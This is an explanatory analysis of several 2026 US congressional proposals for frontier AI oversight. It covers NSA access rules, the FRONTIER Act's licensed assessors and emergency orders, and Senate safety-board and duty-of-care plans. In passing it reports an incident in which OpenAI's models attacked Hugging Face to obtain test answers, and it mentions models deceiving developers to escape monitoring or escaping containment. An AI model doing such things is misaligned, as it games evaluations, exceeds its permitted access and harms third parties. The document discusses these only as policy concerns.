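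### Does "voluntary security guidance" amount to a clearance?

A provider that breaks the access rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. The guidance covers how to protect models from attack and keep foreign actors from using them for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. The fine makes this "voluntary" guidance sound compulsory, and the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue it. If every developer needed the guidance, the NSA could block a release by not issuing it.

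The fine applies only to a provider that breaks the access rule. A developer that handed over its model on time could release it after 21 days without owing a fine, even if it had received no guidance. It could also release the model after receiving guidance that described it as a serious danger. The bill calls the steps a company might take in response to guidance "voluntary" and never requires them.

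The guidance matters much more for a developer that missed the deadline. If the model stayed on sale, the fine would keep growing until the NSA issued its guidance, even after the developer sent the weights. A slow agency could therefore double a company's fine without the company doing anything further wrong. The NSA would not be deciding whether the model was safe, since the fine would end whatever the guidance said. A company might even argue that general guidance was enough to end the fine, because the text does not require the NSA to write separate guidance for each model.

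S. 5061 therefore creates a duty to give access, with a badly drafted penalty. The NSA's advice could still influence developers in practice. Mills (2026) writes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the June export controls on Anthropic's models followed a report that their safeguards could be bypassed. If the NSA found a similar weakness during its 21 days, the Commerce Department could respond in the same way, so a developer would be rash to ignore the agency's letter. That threat would come from export law, though, and exists whether or not Congress passes this bill.

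The bill says elsewhere that taking part in a separate intelligence-sharing programme does not count as "regulatory approval" of an AI system. A similar sentence about the guidance, and a deadline for issuing it, would remove most of the doubt about what the drafters intended.

### From day 21 to a cured violation

For example, a developer that plans to release a model on 1 October must give the NSA access by 10 September. If the developer does so and registers the model, it can release the model on 1 October even if the testers have not finished.

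If it sends the NSA nothing and releases the model anyway, events might run as follows:

- 12 October: NIST's director finds that the developer broke the access rule and notifies the attorney general.
- 15 October: the attorney general sends the developer a notice, which starts a seven-day period to put things right.
- 20 October: the developer takes the model off the market and gives the NSA access. It has to do both to cure the violation.
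- 10 November: the developer can release the model again, assuming that a second release needs its own 21 days.

The developer goes three weeks without sales but apparently owes no fine for having sold an untested model for 19 days, because the attorney general must offer it a chance to cure the violation before starting a case.

A company with a very profitable model might prefer to pay the fine. If it ignored the notice, kept selling, and received the NSA's guidance on 20 November, the model would have been available for 50 days without guidance, and the minimum fine would be $5 million. If the NSA took another 30 days, the minimum would rise to $8 million. A court could impose more, since the bill sets no maximum, but the minimum is a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's.

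A developer that has published its model's weights cannot cure a violation, because it cannot withdraw the weights. The bill's fine covers only a model "controlled by" the violator, so the developer could also argue that it lost control on the day of publication and owes nothing more.

### The American AI Security Act

Rep. Josh Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee's cyber subcommittee. In June 2025 he and three colleagues introduced a bill to have the NSA write a "playbook" for protecting American AI from foreign adversaries, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). The bill gave the agency an advisory role and did not involve handing over models for testing before release.

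A year later, Rep. Josh Gottheimer wanted something stronger. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he argued that a purely voluntary framework would leave AI as "the Wild West". He accepted that Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed responsible companies would work with the government, but said the country could not rely on every developer to do so.

He and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026, according to Mills. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA "full access" before release. The agency would evaluate whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This list does not include nuclear weapons, which the Romney bill and Obernolte's CAISI bill both cover.

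Mills mentions no compute threshold, time limit or penalty, and does not say what would happen if the NSA found a model dangerous. The only duty he describes is to provide access, which would leave the developer to decide whether to release the model, as under Warner's bill. However, he calls the process a mandatory "review", which might suggest that the NSA could block a release.

The two bills differ more in what the NSA would look for. The House bill lists the dangers, so developers would know what to prepare for. But three of the four kinds of weapon or attack it lists lie partly or wholly outside the agency's usual expertise in computers and communications, so the NSA would probably have to borrow chemists, biologists and radiation specialists. Warner's bill leaves the board to identify the dangers. Without waiting for Congress, the board could add a model's ability to escape human control,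 for instance, but nobody would know what the tests should cover until the board made its list.

A small water utility that learned of a new danger through Warner's testbed would have to find its own money for repairs. Three days after the House bill, Gottheimer introduced a separate measure that would help with this, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would authorise $100 million for a programme from 2027 to 2031 that gives operators of critical infrastructure free use of frontier models to find and fix flaws in their systems (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Small, rural and publicly owned operators would get priority.

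### Reception and prospects

Sen. Mark Warner's bill, S. 5061, attracted little visible support. PRIA lists no cosponsors or votes for it, and the announcement from Warner's office names outside supporters for three other bills in the package but none for this one. The House bill has a Republican sponsor, but it had not reached a floor vote when Mills wrote about it in September. No leading AI company appears to have taken a public position on either bill.

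Mills sees the House bill as directly conflicting with the administration's voluntary approach. The conflict may be smaller, because the executive order rules out only mandatory licensing and preclearance, and a bill can require developers to show the NSA a model without requiring either, as long as they remain free to release it. The White House has also given the NSA a central part in its own testing framework. It would still have to accept a mandatory requirement, which it had avoided in the order, and Warner would need Republican votes that he had not begun to collect. In September, Warner put forward a separate bill for an AI Safety Board.

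## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private assessors and federal emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department, rather than sending new models to the NSA as Warner's and Gottheimer's bills would. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party.

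### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the frontier AI title of the sponsors' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the draft as a compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte had long wanted to block state AI laws, and Trahan accepted the block in exchange for federal safety rules. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

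The draft had 45 sections, many about schools, jobs and research. The July bill kept only the rules for frontier models and changed them considerably. Under the draft, as Rep. Trahan's office summarised it, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an IVO, and CAISI would have licensed the IVOs. The July bill requires an IVO only for the largest developers and makes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security responsible for licensing. It also cuts the time for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and adds the emergency orders.

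The sponsors narrowed the block on state laws to those covering catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but removed its three-year limit. They also dropped a section protecting whistleblowers. Bullock had called that section too weak because it covered only employees who reported a breach of federal law, and Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen the section.

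The changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases. But Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six sponsors, described it as "not perfect" but a bill that could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

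### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts these companies into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

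| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model no later than its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce; report regularly on risks from internal use |
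| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework or an auditor. The under secretary could not fix this by lowering the thresholds, because the bill only allows raising them.

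The safety framework explains how a company measures catastrophic risk, what level of risk it will tolerate, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. An IVO would go further and judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most violations of these duties carry a fine of up to $1 million a day.

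### Subramanyam's containment proposal

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and another sponsor, cited the incident as a reason to pass it. But the bill would mainly have required OpenAI to report such an incident afterwards. It requires a company's framework to cover protecting model weights from theft or tampering, but does not expressly require it to cover preventing a model from getting out of the company's systems.

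Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam sought in August to add containment language to the bill and pushed for a September markup. Containment means preventing a model from reaching systems outside the environment where its developer runs it. For a hacking test, this could mean cutting the test computers off from the internet and having a separate system stop the test if the model finds a way out.

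The under secretary could probably require such measures without an amendment, because the bill's list of framework topics is a minimum. Writing containment into the statute would still be better, because the requirement would then not depend on who held the post.

### What an IVO would judge

The assessment is about catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

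- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The IVO decides whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

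This standard is permissive. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected benefits are five times the expected damage of $10 billion. Under this standard, the developer could refuse even a cheap safeguard that would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%. The benefits might also go mostly to the company and its customers, while other people bore the risk.

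An IVO need not calculate this way, because the bill does not prescribe a formula. To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary must find every part adequate. The under secretary could use that power to insist on methods that give extra weight to very large disasters.

The IVO would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work would cover internal use as well as released models. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the under secretary at the same time so the company could not tone it down first. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings.

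The assessment covers the company's whole approach to risk and is not tied to release dates. The bill therefore does not require every model to be evaluated before deployment. A company could release several models between two reports without waiting for the IVO's opinion.

It would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the first suitable one gets its licence. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first such licence were issued on 1 October 2027, these developers would have until 1 October 2028 to retain an IVO.

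### When the assessor finds a problem

After an unfavourable report, the company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the company must send the IVO's opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

The company can be fined for failing to describe its corrective actions, but the bill sets no fine for failing to take them. A false promise could be punished as material misrepresentation. A company that openly proposed an inadequate fix would face only bad publicity, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

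Bullock had found the same weakness in the June draft. The under secretary might try to fix it through the licensing rules, which must address "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase could refer to correcting the IVO, and Bullock notes that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

If an IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of that determination. This deadline does not limit how long the IVO can investigate first.

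### The emergency order

The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could do this to developers in all three tiers, without a referral. A restriction could, for example, cut off public access while letting hospitals and security researchers keep using the model.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or near, but the disaster itself may not have to be. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents that risk today. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but a secretary who wanted to act early would have a reasonable argument.

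The secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that explains the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days requires a new finding.

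The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order but also makes the decision, so the hearing is hardly independent.

Ordinary court review is available only after a final order. If the secretary suspended a model for 45 days under a provisional order and then let it lapse, the developer might never get a judge to review the evidence, although it could bring a constitutional claim at any time. The bill limits this abuse by barring a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

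Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Wilful violators also face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Orders also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that developers would still decide whether to release a model. The emergency orders partly address this. Developers would not need approval before releasing a model, but the secretary could stop a release that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, provided the government learned of it in time and the weights were not already public.

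Section 8 would also be the only legal means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that the export controls on its models illegally bypassed the process. The administration could have replied that it was acting on some other danger, which the clause does not cover.

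### A case from finding to court

Suppose a very large developer has a popular model on the market. On 1 March its IVO discovers that a simple trick defeats the model's safeguards and gets it to write working code for taking over hospital drug pumps. The IVO concludes that an attacker could kill hundreds of patients at once and that this is an imminent catastrophic risk, so it must notify the commerce secretary by 4 March.

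The secretary gives the developer two days to fix the problem, but the engineers need at least three weeks. On 8 March the secretary serves a provisional order that suspends public access but leaves the model available to hospitals' security teams. The order must describe the danger and state what would end the suspension, for instance a new safeguard that withstands a specified set of attacks. Congress gets a copy by 11 March.

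The developer thinks the IVO has exaggerated, because the code worked only on pumps that the manufacturer no longer sells. It asks for a hearing on 15 March. On 14 April, the last possible day, the secretary upholds the order. A provisional order ends seven days after such a decision or 45 days after service, whichever comes first, so this one will lapse on 21 April. If the secretary does not act by then, the suspension ends and cannot resume on the same facts.

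The secretary issues a final order on 20 April that lasts until 19 July. The developer can now challenge the evidence in court, 43 days after losing its public customers. It sues on 22 April in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., the only court that can hear the case. The judge must set a schedule by 2 May, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

The judge decides whether the order was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, so the developer needs to show more than that the IVO was too cautious. The developer has a good case if the secretary ignored the evidence about the old pumps, but the order will probably survive if the secretary considered that evidence and explained that thousands of hospitals still use the pumps. The losing side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days.

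Repairing the model may be faster. Once the new safeguard is ready, the developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. Defying the order by keeping the model online from 8 March to 20 April could cost the developer $430 million, in addition to any criminal charges.

### Can a company hire its own judge?

This process works only if the IVO reports what it finds. Under the July bill, the developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, so an IVO that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Bullock makes this criticism of an Illinois law under which companies pay their auditors, and predicts that auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thought the federal draft could avoid this because it let an agency write detailed rules on auditors' independence.

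The July bill keeps that approach. It requires rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses that independence or approves models whose safeguards prove inadequate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

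These safeguards are substantial, but the bill leaves out the most important details. It bans payments to the yearly compliance auditor that depend on the result, and forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other. It contains no such bans for IVOs, whose judgement matters more, and leaves the subject to the under secretary. It also does not expressly stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

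The threat of losing a licence is also weaker than it looks, because catastrophes are rare and a careless IVO could approve bad safeguards for years before anyone noticed. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill lets victims of catastrophic harm sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would accept work that could bankrupt them after one honest mistake. But Bullock regarded the fear of lawsuits as the only thing discouraging companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors under the Illinois law, and H.R. 9925 removes most of that fear for the assessors themselves.

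On 19 November 2026 Trahan published revisions that answer the objection more directly. The government would assign evaluators to developers, so a lenient report could no longer help an evaluator win the next contract. This is a much better solution than more disclosure of conflicts of interest. But it would also let an administration assign a hostile evaluator to a company it disliked. Random assignment from a list of qualified evaluators would reduce that risk.

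The revisions also add corrective orders for cases where safeguards are inadequate but a catastrophe is not imminent. In the example above, the government could require repairs before the flaw became an emergency. A new Office of AI Security would administer the system instead of an under secretary with no dedicated budget. Trahan would also let states keep stronger laws, giving up much of the uniform national standard that had attracted Obernolte to the project.

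### The rival SAFE AI Act outline

Representatives Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released a competing outline on the same day. Their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act shares its short name with a separate Warner bill, which would bar federal agencies from using certain AI models, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026).

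The House outline has much in common with the FRONTIER Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create what Jacobs called "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and Maloy wanted Utah to be free to set its own safeguards.

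The larger difference is who tests the models and when. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models inside the companies before any use. This would avoid the conflict of interest in Obernolte and Trahan's July bill and could catch dangers that a six-monthly report might miss. But the government would have to recruit many more specialists, whereas IVOs could pay market salaries and pass the cost on to developers.

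Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the legislative text and working with the relevant committees. The Congress had just over six weeks left when they released the outline.

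## The Senate proposals of September 2026: a safety board and a duty of care

In the weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, senators were working on two competing plans for frontier AI. Warner and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, published the text of their plan for an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill built around a duty of care but had published nothing by mid-September, so most of what is known about their plan comes from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to reporters anonymously.

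### Warner's AI Safety Board

Warner and Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 on 24 September. Warner's July bill, which would send new models to the NSA, provides no way to settle disagreements about test results, as the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out.

The September bill uses a board in the Commerce Department instead of the NSA. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), compared with 21 days in the July bill. Developers would also need safety plans, and the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

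A developer would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. If a company discovered on 3 August that its AI agents had broken into another firm's servers, it would have until 2 September to report the incident, or until 6 August if the threat counted as imminent. The company would probably be the first to judge which deadline applied, and it would have a reason to prefer the later one.

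The board's power to act on a bad test result depends mainly on its standards. Roll Call calls them enforceable but mentions no power to block a release. If a standard required models to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, and the board's testers easily got such help, the board could treat the result as a violation. If the testers found a danger that no standard covered, the government would have 45 days' warning but not necessarily a way to stop the release. Cruz complained that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, so he evidently expected them to do more than advise.

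### What is known of the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar plan

Reuters published the main terms on 11 September, in a story by Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A second story, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), added the commerce secretary's role. All of the following rests on unnamed sources:

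- **Duty of care** (two Senate aides): developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- **Proof** (an aide and a lobbyist): the commerce secretary could ask developers to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
- **Blocking** (an aide and a person familiar with the talks): the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.
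- **State laws** (two aides): states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with designing biological or nuclear weapons.

The negotiators were still discussing all of these terms. Thune's spokesperson declined to comment, and Cruz confirmed only that the three were working on catastrophic risks.

Klobuchar went further, telling Reuters in a statement that her aims included "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". She was therefore on record as wanting compulsory government involvement in testing, but Thune and Cruz were not on record as having accepted it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

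Aides told Roll Call that the plan built on the bill Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in 2024. If the Reuters accounts are right, it had changed a great deal, because the power to block unsafe models would not depend on any wrongdoing, unlike the ban in the earlier bill.

### What a duty of care requires

A duty of care obliges people to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in their position. For example, a restaurant with a gas stove should have it inspected from time to time. If the stove explodes because of a defect that no inspection would have found, the restaurant has met its duty, even though people were hurt. The restaurant would breach its duty if the owner smelled gas and did nothing.

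American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $20 million safeguard would halve that chance. The expected damage is $100 million, so the safeguard would prevent $50 million in damage on average, and a reasonable developer would pay for it. The FRONTIER Act's standard is more lenient, and a very profitable model could meet it without the safeguard. The senators might define reasonable care differently in their bill.

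The duty would also get stricter as people learned more. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could expect a model to attack another company to get the answers to a test. That argument would be hard to make after OpenAI's models did this to Hugging Face. Neither Congress nor an agency would have to amend anything for the duty to become stricter, whereas Warner's board would have to write a new standard.

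The drawback of a duty of care is that developers could not look up what it required. Restaurants have fire codes and decades of experience, but frontier developers have few settled practices, and their engineers disagree about which safeguards are worthwhile. The duty also does not by itself require a company to allow outside testing of its model, although one that did no testing would struggle to prove that it had been careful.

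In most areas of law, courts enforce a duty of care after someone has been hurt and sues. The plan described to Reuters would let the commerce secretary ask for proof before anything went wrong. This is a significant improvement for catastrophic risks, since a lawsuit would do little for the victims of a pandemic, and the developer might go bankrupt before compensating them. But the secretary would need staff who could judge whether a safety argument was sound.

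### Who would decide to block a model

An aide and a lobbyist told Rozen that federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a release. This could mean that the government would need a judge's permission first, or that it would act alone and the company could sue afterwards. The negotiators had not settled the structure.

The difference matters most when the evidence is disputed. For example, a developer might plan to publish a model's weights on 1 December, and government testers might report on 20 November that the model gives workable instructions for making a virus more contagious. The developer's biologist might then reply that one step is wrong and the method would fail.

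If the decision is the agency's, the commerce secretary signs an order on 25 November and the release stops, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work. The developer can sue later, but when two competent biologists disagree, a judge will usually accept as reasonable the secretary's decision to side with either one.

If a judge decides, the Commerce Department must file a lawsuit and prove that the model is too dangerous to release. The two biologists testify. If the judge finds them equally convincing, the department loses because it has the burden of proof. It also has to get a temporary order before 1 December, since a ruling in January would come too late. Judges can issue such orders within a day or two, but this one would have almost no time to learn the virology.

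Requiring a judge's permission would protect developers from a secretary who wanted to punish a company or help its rival. The export controls of June 2026 make that concern plausible. But the requirement would also slow the government down in the most urgent cases. One compromise would let the secretary block a release for ten days, after which the block would lapse unless a judge extended it.

| | AI Safety Board bill | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar plan |
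|---|---|---|
| Status in September 2026 | Introduced on 24 September | Under negotiation, no text published |
| Main duties | Give the board access 45 days before release; follow its standards; have a safety plan; report incidents | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic risks; prove it if the commerce secretary asks (unnamed sources) |
| Role in testing | The AI Safety Board would get access to new models | Klobuchar wanted government experts involved |
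| Stopping a release | Enforceable standards, but no reported power to block | Government could block some models, with a role for federal courts (unnamed sources) |
| State laws | Cruz objected that a federal standard must deal with them | Would block some of them (unnamed sources) |

### From momentum to standstill

Stan reported that Cruz had cancelled a committee markup planned for before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. But on 10 September, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

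The optimism lasted about a day. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 11 September the negotiations were in trouble over how far the bill should go, though it still described the bill as the most likely route to action that year. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already raised her concerns on X. In a post quoted by Rozen, she wrote that meaningful legislation would have experts at the national laboratories test whether the most powerful models could enable cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. A duty of care would not guarantee that such tests took place.

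She repeated the point on the Senate floor on 15 September, calling for independent testing and an end to letting the industry do as it liked. She also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Her opposition mattered because the bill had to go through her committee and then needed Democratic votes on the floor.

Thune told reporters the same day that the bill was the "right approach" but that he did not know whether it would get "any traction". Cruz said his committee was working hard towards a possible markup and still needed a bipartisan agreement. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch that day had not covered AI regulation in depth.

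On 16 September, Thune and Schumer received the coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The letter urged them to let the government set binding safety standards and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The second demand conflicted with a part of the plan that Cruz considered essential.

The senators also had little time. When the Reuters story appeared, the Senate was due to meet for only three weeks before the elections on 3 November, and the House for only one.

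On the morning of 29 September, Semafor reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated, that the two parties had not yet agreed on the bill, and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

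### Cruz's objection to Warner's bill

Later that day, while technology executives were at the White House for the announcement of a voluntary safety accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. He had planned to ask on 24 September, the day he introduced it. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he told Virginia reporters (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Since he expected to fail, he presumably wanted to make a Republican object in public.

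Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible and that every senator he had spoken to, from either party, thought Congress needed to act. He wanted to address safety before jobs or liability. Schatz attacked voluntary rules, asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed to incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed and said the bill could be part of a wider approach to keeping AI under control.

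Cruz objected, and the request failed. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar. But he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and he described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. Two weeks earlier, Warner had argued in a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), that the country could improve safety without losing that race.

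Cruz also complained that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He was right about the haste, because unanimous consent would have sent the House a five-day-old bill that no committee had amended or voted on. His charge of secrecy was less convincing, since Warner's bill was on his website, while Cruz and two colleagues had been negotiating theirs in private.

His objection to Commerce's power also seems somewhat inconsistent with the plan he was negotiating, if the aides and the lobbyist described it accurately. That plan would let the commerce secretary demand proof of a company's precautions and let the government block models. The important difference may have been the judges, in which case the two sides were closer than the floor debate suggested, at least on blocking releases, and state laws were probably the harder problem.

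Warner's claim that everyone wanted to act was weaker evidence for his bill than he implied, because a senator can believe Congress should act and still reject a safety board, as Cruz did.

### The lame-duck session and the next Congress

Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing the bill and expected Congress not to return until after the elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz thought the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

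In October, while the talks were still paused, Cantwell set out in a framework what she would want from a bill that needed her support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the framework as a guide for executive action as well as legislation.

The elections strengthened her position. Democrats will control the Senate from January, so Thune will no longer decide which bills reach the floor and Cruz will lose the committee chair, possibly to Cantwell. Republicans who want to override state laws therefore have a reason to compromise in December, while Democrats who want stricter testing have a reason to wait. But even if they wait, Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate and, in all likelihood, President Trump's signature.

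## Which models and companies each bill would cover

The bills assign duties based on four kinds of criteria: the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company behind it, what the model can do, and what people use it for.

| Bill | Trigger | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar (S. 3312, 2023) | Risky use in biometric data collection, critical infrastructure or criminal justice | Congress |
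| Romney (S. 5616, 2024) | More than 10^26 training operations; general-purpose, or built for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber work; accessible to US users | Congress, on the commerce secretary's advice |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (S. 2938, 2025) | More than 10^26 training operations | Energy secretary, if Congress approves |
| Warner's NSA bill (S. 5061, July 2026) | High performance, actual or potential, at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health | A board at NIST revises the tests |
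| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July 2026) | More than 10^26 training operations; heavier duties for companies with high revenue and AI spending | Commerce under secretary, upwards only |

The American AI Security Act and the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar plan, both from September 2026, are missing because their triggers are unclear.

### Estimating training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the computing power used to train a language model:

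operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To predict each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the common threshold of 10^26. Stopping at 33 trillion tokens would make the model slightly worse but reduce the total to 9.9 × 10^25, and none of the compute-based bills would cover it.

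Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the model in the example used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, its total would drop to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold.

Training continues after this main run. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that worked. The House text of the FRONTIER Act expressly counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The Romney bill refers to a "total quantity of compute power", which probably includes them too, but it does not list the stages of training.

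### Four invented models

The differences between the triggers are easiest to see with examples:

- A start-up trains the model above with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it has spent $400 million on AI and earned $10 million.
- Another company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including many answers written by a much larger model. This technique is called distillation. Training takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, and the model is extremely good at breaking into computers.
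- A Chinese laboratory with no American office trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights.
- One of the largest American developers trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and lets only its own engineers use it, to write code.

| | Start-up's model | Distilled model | Foreign model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
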